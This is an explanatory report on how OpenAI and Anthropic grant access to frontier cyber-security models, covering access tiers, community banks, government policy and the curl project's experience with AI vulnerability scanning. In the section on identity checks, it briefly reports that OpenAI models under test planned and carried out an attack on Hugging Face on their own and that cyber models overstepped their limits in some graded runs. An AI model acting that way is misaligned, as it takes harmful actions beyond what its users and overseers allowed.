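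In August OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates of 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, 2.0% for the same model under Blue, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red. OpenAI designed the test around work that Blue isn't meant to cover, so the 2.0% is little evidence of Blue's value to a hospital's security team. But for a professional who attacks systems with permission, Blue is barely different from having no approval.

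The level above these is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for vulnerability research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rates the model's cyber abilities "Critical". OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were among the first users, and OpenAI planned to admit all Red customers over the following weeks.

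By the end of November, the two companies had much the same three-level structure. The main remaining difference is how much each publishes about its standard for granting access.

### OpenAI's case for taking applications

OpenAI explained in its April post that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and said it would automate the checks over time so that access depended less on manual decisions. The first pillar of its action plan, published around the end of April, is "Democratizing cyber defense".

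*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, CNN) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, making the same case more bluntly. Baker said OpenAI should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", and that defence should not be just for "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies". The Fortune 50 are the largest American companies by revenue. At the time, OpenAI was opening the programme to vetted federal, state and local government offices.

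OpenAI has done better on the second of Baker's two separate claims. A town council's IT department could apply to OpenAI in the spring, when most organisations could join Glasswing only if Anthropic picked them. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in Daybreak credits, which addresses the cost as well, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* is addressed to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, who may express interest but are not guaranteed money or model access. An ordinary small business doesn't obviously belong to any of those groups.

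OpenAI's claim that it is not the sole determinant of who gets access is harder to sustain. Its argument is essentially that a rule decides, so nobody at the company has to pick favourites. That works only if the rule is enough to settle each case. According to the help page, OpenAI weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Software can check a passport, but a person has to judge that last criterion, and a security vendor with ten million customers will look stronger on it than a firm that protects only itself. Anthropic's preference for widely used code is similar.

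Baker said OpenAI would take "some guidance from the White House". That would reduce the company's authority, but it wouldn't give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

### A freelancer, a consultancy and a foreign firm

A freelance security researcher can normally get access only to the Blue tier. OpenAI says a few individuals have Red as an exception, but there is no way to apply for one. Individual access used to be broader. In April OpenAI included researchers among the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the August post said both tiers were available to approved individuals. OpenAI had intended the programme to avoid deciding centrally who could defend themselves, but as the models got stronger, it stopped taking individual applications for the tools that skilled individuals most wanted.

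There is a reasonable explanation for this based on risk. An organisation can supervise its staff, restrict where requests come from and be sued for a meaningful sum. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have reconciled this reasoning with the April principle. A freelancer might get round the rule by forming a company, since OpenAI publishes no minimum size for Red applicants, but it is unclear whether that would work.

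The ten-person consultancy can apply for Red, but its chances are hard to estimate. Anthropic tells small testing firms which accreditations, certificates or client references it accepts, while OpenAI says only that it may ask about the firm's "cybersecurity capabilities". This could make OpenAI's process more flexible for an unusual but competent firm, though it also means the firm can't prepare.

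If OpenAI approves the consultancy, the firm may test systems it doesn't own, provided the owner has explicitly authorised the work. But the same help page restricts Daybreak to "approved internal use" and forbids extending it to customers or "customer-facing workflows". A penetration test for a paying client arguably counts as both authorised testing, which is permitted, and customer work, which may not be. OpenAI directs firms with external work to its partner programme, which it says lets approved partners such as Accenture use Blue or Red in managed services and customer engagements.

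To join, a firm submits a form, and if its work looks like a good fit, OpenAI "will reach out to initiate discussions". Although firms apply, the process is close to an invitation in practice. Given the uncapped indemnity, a cautious consultancy would want a written answer before it put Red into a client contract.

A small foreign firm must first be in an eligible region. OpenAI says on its troubleshooting page that Daybreak "isn't available in every region" but doesn't list the regions. It may have good reasons for excluding some, including sanctions and identity documents it can't reliably check. It publishes the intake form in Swedish, with the contract terms in English, so it evidently expects some applicants from outside the United States. But a firm in Nairobi or Tbilisi, for example, would probably have to apply to find out whether it qualifies. If it doesn't, it can still buy GPT-6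 Astra with standard safeguards, which is more access than outsiders had to Mythos Preview in April.

### When OpenAI says no

When individuals fail verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or give them details of the checks behind it. The verification system sometimes lets them try again.

In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a very large company reported passing the identity check but then being told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was ineligible, which are different problems. The researcher had got into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program instantly. A colleague on the same team got through OpenAI's process after trying several devices. The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps triggered by mistakenly applying through the organisations' route first. OpenAI's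 representative replied that the company could not give reasons and that the programme had no retries or appeals.

OpenAI has apologized on its troubleshooting page for a technical fault in verification. After the fault, it removed access from a number of Blue users and told them to reapply, without promising that they would regain access. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports losing access one day after the welcome email. It is unclear whether the same fault was responsible.

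A couple of forum threads can't show how common wrongful rejections are, since people whom OpenAI approved smoothly have no reason to post. The threads do show what happens to someone who is wrongly rejected. OpenAI could tell applicants that the problem is their region, or an earlier application under the wrong category, without helping forgers. An automated system with fixed criteria should be able to give a reason more easily than a committee can.

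### Identity is not intent

The opposite criticism is that OpenAI lets in too many people. A passport check confirms who somebody is but not what they plan to do. A criminal with a clean record can pass, and so can an intelligence officer who works at a real security company. Hardware keys stop a thief from taking over an account remotely, but they don't stop a verified user from mailing the key to a buyer.

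Admitting more users also raises the chance that at least one of them means harm. If one verified user in a thousand did, a programme with 50 members would probably contain none and a programme with 5,000 would contain about five. OpenAI concedes part of this. It says on its intake form that the checks won't prevent all misuse, and it acknowledges in the August post that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment".

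Identity checks can't prevent misalignment, in which a model does things its user never wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models under test planned and carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by themselves. OpenAI has since worked on this problem. When it tested its cyber models without the safety instructions it normally adds, GPT-5.6 Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of the runs that OpenAI graded, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%. However, more users means more runs, and an incident could still happen at an entirely honest consultancy.

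Identity checks still deter people with something to lose, because they tie each request to a person whom OpenAI can ban and the police can find. OpenAI also monitors use, accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks by default, and limits requests that could severely damage essential services. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about what its users intend.

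The tiers further weaken the objection. The vast majority of the thousands of people OpenAI has admitted have only Blue access, where the models refuse nearly all advanced offensive requests. A malicious Blue user could still get a working exploit for a flaw that is already public, for example, but would gain far less than a malicious Red user.

Some security researchers still think OpenAI has been too cautious. They complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Their argument is strong for routine exploit work, which open-weight models can already do, but much weaker for the Astra models, which they haven't yet matched. It would justify loosening Blue's limits on older models every few months as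 open-weight models catch up, but OpenAI hasn't so far committed to doing that on a schedule.

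## Large banks with access and community banks without it

Banks of any size are attractive targets for criminals with a good flaw-finding model. But in April 2026, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, and the other banks known to have access to the model soon afterwards were also among the largest in the United States. Community banks, the small lenders that mostly serve one town or region, had no way to apply to Anthropic for access.

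### The large banks catch up

JPMorgan's lead over its main rivals was short. Within two weeks of the launch, the chief executives of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs confirmed on earnings calls that their banks had Mythos Preview, according to a Reuters story carried by Gulf Times. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Citigroup was using the model for internal tests and that Bank of America had belonged to Glasswing from the start. If they are right, JPMorgan was never the only bank with access, although it was the only one Anthropic named.

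Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, and one source expected the question to reach the US Treasury. JPMorgan declined to comment. The complaint looks fairly weak as a matter of competition between large banks, because customers rarely choose a bank for its security team's software and JPMorgan's lead over Goldman Sachs lasted weeks at most. Early access mainly helps a bank by letting it repair its systems sooner, which makes a costly breach less likely, and Anthropic's credits paid for much of that work.

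Senior European banking and regulatory sources told Reuters that they knew of no European institution with access. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get the model but that limiting access was right for now. His bank was apparently still outside the programme, so his support for the restriction carries more weight than JPMorgan's would have.

Community banks waited longest for access. They could apply to OpenAI from February, but they could not apply to Anthropic for a Mythos model until October. Before then they needed an invitation, which they were unlikely to get because their code reached too few people.

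### What community bankers and Senator Warren asked for

The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the trade association for these banks, responded within days of the launch. By 15 April, it had approached members of Glasswing about community banks' concerns, spoken to Treasury and White House officials, and set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states (ICBA, 2026).

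ICBA made its main requests to the government. In its June statement on the president's executive order, ICBA (2026) said it wanted "equitable access to federal AI security resources and coordination". Its action plan also called for training and for a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate their response to new flaws. These requests are more modest than asking for a place in Glasswing, and probably more useful to a bank with two IT staff.

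The American Bankers Association, whose members include the largest banks, took a similar position. Its president, Rob Nichols, said the order's success would depend on organisations of all sizes, including community banks, getting timely threat intelligence and effective tools, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026).

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked instead for stricter supervision of banks and their vendors, better sharing of threat information, and an end to cuts in the government's own cybersecurity staff. She made these requests in a letter of 3 June to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which she alone signed (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She criticised Bessent for doing no more than meeting the heads of big banks and requesting the model for Treasury, but she didn't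 ask for small banks to get it.

ICBA wanted help for its members, while Warren wanted examiners to hold banks to a higher standard. These goals are compatible, but supervision costs small banks proportionately more. Smaller banks spend 11% to 15.5% of their payroll on regulatory compliance, compared with 6% to 10% at the largest banks, according to survey data reported in Providence Business News' *Cybersecurity more than just a line item for small community banks*.

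### The dispute over sharing findings

A large bank with Mythos could help a small one by telling it about flaws in software that both run. At first, the partners' contracts hindered this. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) includes the full letter.

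Gottheimer wrote that Anthropic had made participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from telling other organisations about critical vulnerabilities. He asked Anthropic to nullify that restriction. His example was a large utility or hospital that uses Mythos to find a flaw and wants to warn smaller organisations that rely on similar systems. He accepted that some vetting of recipients would be appropriate. He also urged OpenAI to give participants in Trusted Access for Cyber the same freedom to share warnings.

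Anthropic disputed part of this account. A spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). The spokesperson said that partners had asked for confidentiality because they were sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them, and that Anthropic had included it in their contracts.

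Both accounts can be true. But a clause meant only to protect a partner's secrets would normally let the partner reveal them. Anthropic had to tell partners that they could generally disclose their own membership and findings, which suggests that the contracts restricted the partners as well as Anthropic.

Gottheimer's office credited his letter with the change. But Anthropic had told partners about the change in the days before he released the letter, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The public release therefore didn't cause the change, though Anthropic may have received the letter earlier.

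It is also unclear how much information sharing the original terms prevented in practice. On 12 May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reported that large banks were already helping to inform smaller ones so that they could prepare. Anthropic had begun notifying partners of the new terms that same week, so the banks may have been sharing information that only the new terms allowed, or giving general warnings that the old terms also allowed.

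### What a small bank can learn from a partner

Under the new terms, partners may share findings, good practice, tools and code with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. Partners must follow responsible disclosure norms, which usually means telling the software's maker first and holding back details until there is a fix.

Suppose JPMorgan finds a flaw in a remote-access product that a twelve-branch Ohio bank also uses. JPMorgan can advise the smaller bank to switch off the affected feature until the maker releases a patch, and it can share a script that checks whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. This help is valuable and costs the Ohio bank almost nothing.

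But the Ohio bank has no right to a warning, because partners share at their own discretion and Anthropic doesn't require them to warn anyone outside the programme. JPMorgan may not know which products the Ohio bank runs, or may not want to describe a flaw so precisely that it reveals details about its own systems. Joining an industry body that receives such warnings would solve the problem of JPMorgan not knowing the bank's products better than a personal contact there would.

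Warnings also can't replace a search of the bank's own systems. Several sources told Reuters that Mythos was especially good at chaining together weaknesses that are minor on their own. At the Ohio bank, these might be a forgotten test account, an old print server, and a setting that lets the print server reach the customer database. Together they could give an intruder the customer records. JPMorgan's findings can't reveal that chain, because it exists only in the Ohio bank's own combination of software and settings. The bank would have to run a capable model on its own network, or pay someone else to do so, and run it again after the repair to check that the chain was broken.

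A community bank can now apply to Anthropic for the lowest tier of verified access, or use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, to look for flaws in code it has written. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. This condition matters more to a bank than to most firms, and a bank that sends its code or network logs to the model must accept that Anthropic will store them. Anthropic is building a version of the monitoring that leaves the data on the customer's infrastructure.

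### The cost of a hundred passes

Price was a second barrier. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A bank that used it to analyze 20 million tokens of code and configuration files, and got back 2 million tokens of analysis, would pay $500 for input and $250 for output, or $750 in total. Reuters put the price at exactly five times that of Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best widely available model, so the same work would cost $150 on Opus 4.7.

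A bank needs more than one pass, because the model can miss a flaw the first time and the bank's systems keep changing. Two passes a week would be about 100 a year.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One pass | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | $25 / $125 | $750 | $75,000 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | $10 / $50 | $300 | $30,000 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | $8 / $40 | $240 | $24,000 |
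| Opus 4.7, for comparison | $5 / $25 | $150 | $15,000 |

A small bank could hire a junior employee for $75,000. It would notice a $24,000 expense too, but most banks that can use the results could afford it. The price had fallen a long way by the time community banks could apply for a Mythos model, so cost kept out fewer of them than the closed list had.

One of Reuters' sources also thought smaller banks lacked the processing power to use the model. Mythos users reach it over the internet and don't run it on their own machines, so the source may have meant the test systems a bank needs to try out attacks and repairs without disturbing its customers.

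Staff are the larger expense. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use Mythos before they started looking for bugs. Wall Street banks had to deal with several hundred to thousands of low- and moderate-severity flaws. They patched some of these in days, which might previously have taken weeks, and some banks may have to take systems offline more often to keep up.

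If 100 passes at the Ohio bank produced 400 findings, and an employee needed an average of three hours to check each one and dismiss it or arrange a repair, the work would take 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks full-time. At $70 an hour, including benefits, it would cost $84,000, three and a half times the price of the model. These figures are only illustrative, but staff would still cost more than the model even if each finding took an hour.

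Many small banks don't have that employee. Greg Germanowski, the information security officer at Centreville Bank in Rhode Island, told Providence Business News that larger banks often keep full teams of analysts, while his relies on outside partners for its back-end systems and digital platforms. He said this gives the bank the same capabilities without having them in-house. For a bank like his, whether its partners have the model matters more than whether the bank itself does.

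### What came of the executive order

In section 2(c)(iii) of his executive order of 2 June, President Trump told federal agencies to ease access to cybersecurity tools and services "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). Trump listed community banks, local utilities and rural hospitals as examples of the infrastructure operators that should benefit, alongside government bodies, including state and local ones.

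Community bankers welcomed Trump's AI order. They had worried about defending themselves while large banks had early access to Mythos, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The headline overstates the order, which requires agencies to help with access but lets them decide when a frontier model is appropriate. An agency could reasonably claim to have complied by offering a community bank a conventional scanner and a training course.

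According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, agencies had 30 days for the actions in section 2 but 60 days for the classified process that determines which models count as covered frontier models. The agencies were therefore supposed to be easing access to these models a month before the government had to decide which models were covered.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to carry out much of this. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in June that it would begin by giving federal partners access to AI platforms, according to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). CISA was also short of staff. Warren wrote in her letter that the administration had cut the agency's workforce by almost a third in 2025.

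The most visible result for banks was Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House (2026) announced on 14 July. ICBA had asked for a clearinghouse, and community banks should benefit if Gold Eagle gets patches out sooner. But it doesn't give them a model to search their own systems for flaws.

Sending flaws to Gold Eagle could also expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to a cybersecurity lawyer cited in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). If a bank reports a flaw in March and is breached through it in May, its report is written proof that it knew about the flaw. A large bank has lawyers to manage that risk, but a small one may stay away. Soon after the launch, PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* noted that the White House hadn't fully explained how companies would take part or how it would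 protect sensitive data.

Some federal help for banks predates Mythos. CISA scans their internet-facing systems for weaknesses and gives them confidential feedback, and Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Risks and Resources* describes Project Fortress, a Treasury effort to improve security and resilience. If the government used a Mythos-class model in these scans, it would come close to IAPS's proposal that an official body test other organisations' defences and hand over only the findings. Small banks would then not need an account or an expert in prompting the model.

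### OpenAI's offer to community banks

Access to the models themselves came from OpenAI. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, lists community and regional banks among the priorities for the company's $1 billion commitment, alongside utilities, local governments and others with few security resources. OpenAI also promised training and technical support. For rural hospitals and local utilities, the nearest equivalent is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, whose members include public hospitals and utilities. The pilot starts with a small group of public-sector and water-system defenders.

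On 23 October, ICBA announced an alliance with OpenAI that gives eligible member banks a route to subsidised Daybreak access, lessons from OpenAI's experts, and sessions where bankers can share their experiences. ICBA presented the alliance as a continuation of its action plan and didn't mention section 2(c)(iii) in the announcement. The president's order may have encouraged OpenAI, but the alliance isn't evidence that agencies carried out his instruction.

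The offer addresses both price and training, which makes it more useful than credits alone. Its limits are mostly in the terms. OpenAI still decides which banks are eligible, and banks that don't belong to ICBA have to use OpenAI's general application form. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use the credit within six months. A bank that comes to depend on Daybreak over the winter could be paying for it itself by spring. ICBA acknowledges the problem to some extent, saying that it and OpenAI will look for "sustainable, cost-effective approaches".

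### Do vendors' repairs protect small banks?

The main argument against giving community banks their own access is that they write little of their own software. They depend on core providers, the companies that run a bank's account records, payments and online banking. A repair by a core provider can protect hundreds of banks, most of which could never have found the flaw themselves. Even a bank with Mythos would need its provider's consent to test the provider's systems by attacking them.

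This is a strong argument, and it probably settles where a scarce model should go first, but vendors can't fix the bank's own settings or network. It also holds only if the vendors have the model and use it. None of Glasswing's twelve launch partners was a core provider, and most other members are unnamed, so a community bank can only find out whether its provider has access by asking.

The provider may not answer the bank's questions. Community banks have told federal regulators that they struggle to get the information they need to assess and monitor core providers, according to The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight*, which covers the three agencies' joint statement of 11 September. A few large providers hold much of the market, so a small bank has little bargaining power. Leaving can mean high fees and a difficult move to another system. The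 bank is still legally responsible for whatever it outsources, as PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* explains.

A concentrated market makes a provider's repairs more valuable, but the provider may also be slower to make them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, had already noted in OCC (2025) that consolidation can weaken the competitive pressure on vendors to offer community banks better products. A provider whose customers can't easily leave may also face less pressure to improve security.

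Fixing vulnerabilities takes time in any case. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta. Installing patches also takes work. Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls protect many company networks, disclosed 26 vulnerabilities on one day in May, American Banker reports, and a community bank with one network engineer could easily fall behind.

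Pape (2026) reported in August, in *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*, that New York's financial regulator had warned banks about a vulnerability in IT software and later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the companies it oversees. The case shows that a firm can be exposed through a vendor's software. It doesn't show that firms ignored the warning, because attackers may have reached some of them before it went out.

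Regulators can pressure vendors in ways a small bank can't. In their September statement, the agencies said that when deciding how closely to supervise a core provider, they would consider how often it has security incidents, how openly it discloses them, and whether it still runs outdated systems. They also said they could act directly against a provider that causes unsafe practices at a bank. They did not ask providers to use AI models to search their code, but an examiner could reasonably start asking whether they do.

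## Open-source maintainers and the case of curl

Companies that supply banks with software write only part of it themselves. Much of the rest comes from open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers. By Anthropic's criterion of reach, some of these volunteers should rank above most companies. Yet they usually have no budget, no lawyer and nobody whose job is security, which makes them the hardest cases for any method of choosing partners.

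### Billions of devices and a handful of people

Phones work out the local time from a text file called the time zone database. Paul Eggert, who teaches computer science at UCLA, maintains it in his spare time. sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet* reports that four billion phones use the file and that Eggert made 218 of the 251 changes to it in the past year. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2 People* (2026), which covers the same analysis, reports that 11 of the 23 core projects examined depend on one or two people.

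curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has a slightly larger team. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who leads it, estimates that it has more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026), he introduces the six people who assess its security reports and take the project's decisions. Membership is voluntary and unpaid.

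curl is still better off than most volunteer projects. Stenberg worked on it as a hobby for 23 years, but it is now his full-time job, and a few of the team sell support to companies. So if a programme's terms were awkward for curl, they would probably have been worse for Eggert.

Apple and Microsoft, two of curl's biggest users, were in Glasswing from the start. Apple has included curl in every version of macOS since 2001, and Microsoft has shipped it with Windows for years. In a September post on Apple's use of curl, Stenberg wrote that Apple had never sponsored the project or bought support from it. Curl's licence allows anyone to use it for free, so Apple is within its rights, but the company got access to the model before curl's developers did.

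### An offer, a contract and a month's wait

Anthropic reached volunteers mainly through the Linux Foundation, one of its launch partners. The foundation gave the job to Alpha-Omega, a nonprofit security project that also received part of Anthropic's $4 million in donations. Alpha-Omega's representatives contacted Stenberg and offered him the model.

Stenberg remarked that Anthropic had left many critical projects, some of them foundations of the internet, out of the initial group. The security vendor Liverton Security, which paraphrases the remark on its blog, adds that Stenberg was not part of Glasswing himself. That is only partly right, because Elektroniktidningen's *Svenska projektet får använda förbjudna LLM:en* reported on 10 April, three days after the launch, that curl would have access by the following Monday. Stenberg's criticism still applies to projects that nobody contacted,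 which probably have less famous maintainers.

Stenberg did not get access on Monday, although he had signed the contract. He wrote on 24 April that the delay was due to "some issues unknown to me", and on 8 May that the roll-out had stalled. In the meantime, the team shipped a release with fixes for eight vulnerabilities, without help from Mythos.

Eventually somebody who already had access offered to scan curl and send Stenberg the report, and he happily accepted. In his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he explained that he wouldn't have had time to try many prompts anyway, so it mattered little to him who ran the model. The report arrived on 6 May, 29 days after the public launch.

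### Five findings become one

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

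Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". AI tools from Aisle, Zeropath and OpenAI had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that earlier tools had already found the easy bugs and that Mythos might do better on other code. curl is an unusually hard target because its maintainers have spent decades testing and reworking it, as Stenberg wrote later that month. He also warned that a project that had never used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws with them.

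Later discoveries suggest that the May scan was incomplete. curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for one release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes them to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. One was 25 years old, so it was already in the code when Mythos scanned it in May.

In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find a much worse flaw, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could put its own data in that memory while someone was uploading a file, and might then run code on their machine. This would take a lot of luck, and a crash was far more likely, but the curl team rated the flaw HIGH, its second-highest rating, for only the third time since 2021.

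The May report had stated that curl contained no memory-safety vulnerabilities, the class this one belongs to. The first scan therefore missed it, unless the mistake entered the code over the summer. The later model may have been better, or the later search more thorough. Either way, a single scan by a stranger was weak evidence for judging the model, including for Stenberg's verdict on it.

### The flood of good reports

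curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, on 1 February because of all the invented reports that AI tools were producing, as Stenberg recalls in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Then the reports became good. By mid-April a new one arrived every 20 hours on average. Drawing on a post that Stenberg titled "The pressure", ilSoftware.it's *Non ce la facciamo più* puts the volume at four or five times the 2024 level.

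| curl release | Date (2026) | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 |
| Next release | Planned for 9 December | 19 pending on 5 December |

Stenberg had announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in the October release, and the total reached 24 by the time it shipped. For each vulnerability, somebody has to confirm the report, write and test a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. The team also maintains three older versions for users who can't upgrade quickly, which required another 55 patches in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 October. It did all this in six weeks, having cut two weeks from its normal schedule to fix the serious flaw sooner.

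The team had already tried taking a break by accepting no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg later called this possibly its best decision in a long while. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which gave companies that depend on curl a good reason to buy a contract, but none did. Stenberg took this to mean that they weren't worried, though it may also mean that few of them know how much they depend on six people.

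Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, on the website where it develops its code. Over 90% of reports in recent years were rated below high severity. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws, and he admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them.

This complicates the argument that partners need a head start, because the curl team, one of the most important groups of defenders, is now so busy that it publicly discloses most of its software's flaws before fixing them. The team does this only for minor flaws, but bankers found that Mythos is good at chaining minor flaws together.

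### Anthropic's scanner

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities and emails the results to their maintainers. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company as saying the service uses its strongest models, including Mythos.

The procedure is far more open than Glasswing's was in April. Core maintainers apply by submitting a configuration file to a public repository, so anyone can see who has applied. Anthropic then judges each case and favours established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software libre* (2026) reports 116 applications by the time of the announcement.

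Anthropic says its free security scans are for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to look into more, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The rule is sensible, because sending more reports to an overwhelmed volunteer doesn't help, but it directs the scans to the projects that are already coping best rather than to those that are struggling.

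No human checks the scanner's findings before they go out. Anthropic had hired security firms to check earlier ones, but they couldn't keep up. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, most without such a review, and knew of 629 fixes. That is more than VulnCheck counted, but only about one fix for every eight reports.

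In a test of an early version, penetration testers examined 97 serious findings and judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the most widely used open-source encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He said an engineer can verify a report right away when it includes a working exploit.

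curl's experience was less impressive. Max Dymond, one of its maintainers, applied at the end of October, and on 5 November an automated email disclosed 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one medium. Stenberg describes the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

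The wrong one included a proposed change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, so the scanner is good at finding flaws but overrates their severity. The team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the rate somewhat. The rate is hard to compare with the 85 out of 97, because those findings were all of high or critical severity and the people judging them didn't have to maintain the code afterwards.

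Users had never run into many of the bugs. Eleven were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote the post, and he thought it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. On 5 December he reported another 25 from the scanner, all low severity, which the team put aside until after the release.

### The model, the scan or the repair

In May, Stenberg said that a scan run by somebody else would be enough. This is probably right for most volunteers, if only because of cost. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cites Anthropic's figures of about $10,000 for scanning FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and just under $20,000 for the OpenBSD operating system. Few volunteers could pay that, so access without credits would have been worth little to them.

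A periodic scan can't do everything the tool can, though. curl's maintainers run AI reviewers on proposed changes before accepting them, and Stenberg says these regularly catch mistakes. A mistake caught at that stage takes a few minutes to fix, but one that a scanner finds after release needs an advisory and perhaps patches for three older versions. Outsiders with AI tools also examine curl's security fixes as soon as they appear, looking for something the team missed. With the strongest model, the maintainers could search first.

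So being scanned is a fair substitute for a one-off audit but a poor one for everyday development. Since October, maintainers have also been able to apply to Anthropic for verified access, though individuals need a paid plan for that.

The Internet Governance Project points out that in Glasswing, Anthropic finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and controls who gets the model, whereas the older bug-bounty market split these jobs among independent parties. By November, Anthropic had roughly 4,100 flaws that it had reviewed and confirmed but not yet reported, partly because it lacked the capacity. Maintainers who run the model learn of a flaw the same day, while the rest must wait for Anthropic to report it and depend on Anthropic to keep its list of unreported flaws from being stolen.

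Stenberg has complained most, however, about the shortage of people who fix things. On 11 April he wrote that very few people who report security problems ever help to fix them. He later asked researchers for a short explanation written by a human, a script that reproduces the problem, and a patch, which can be useful even if it is only 80% right.

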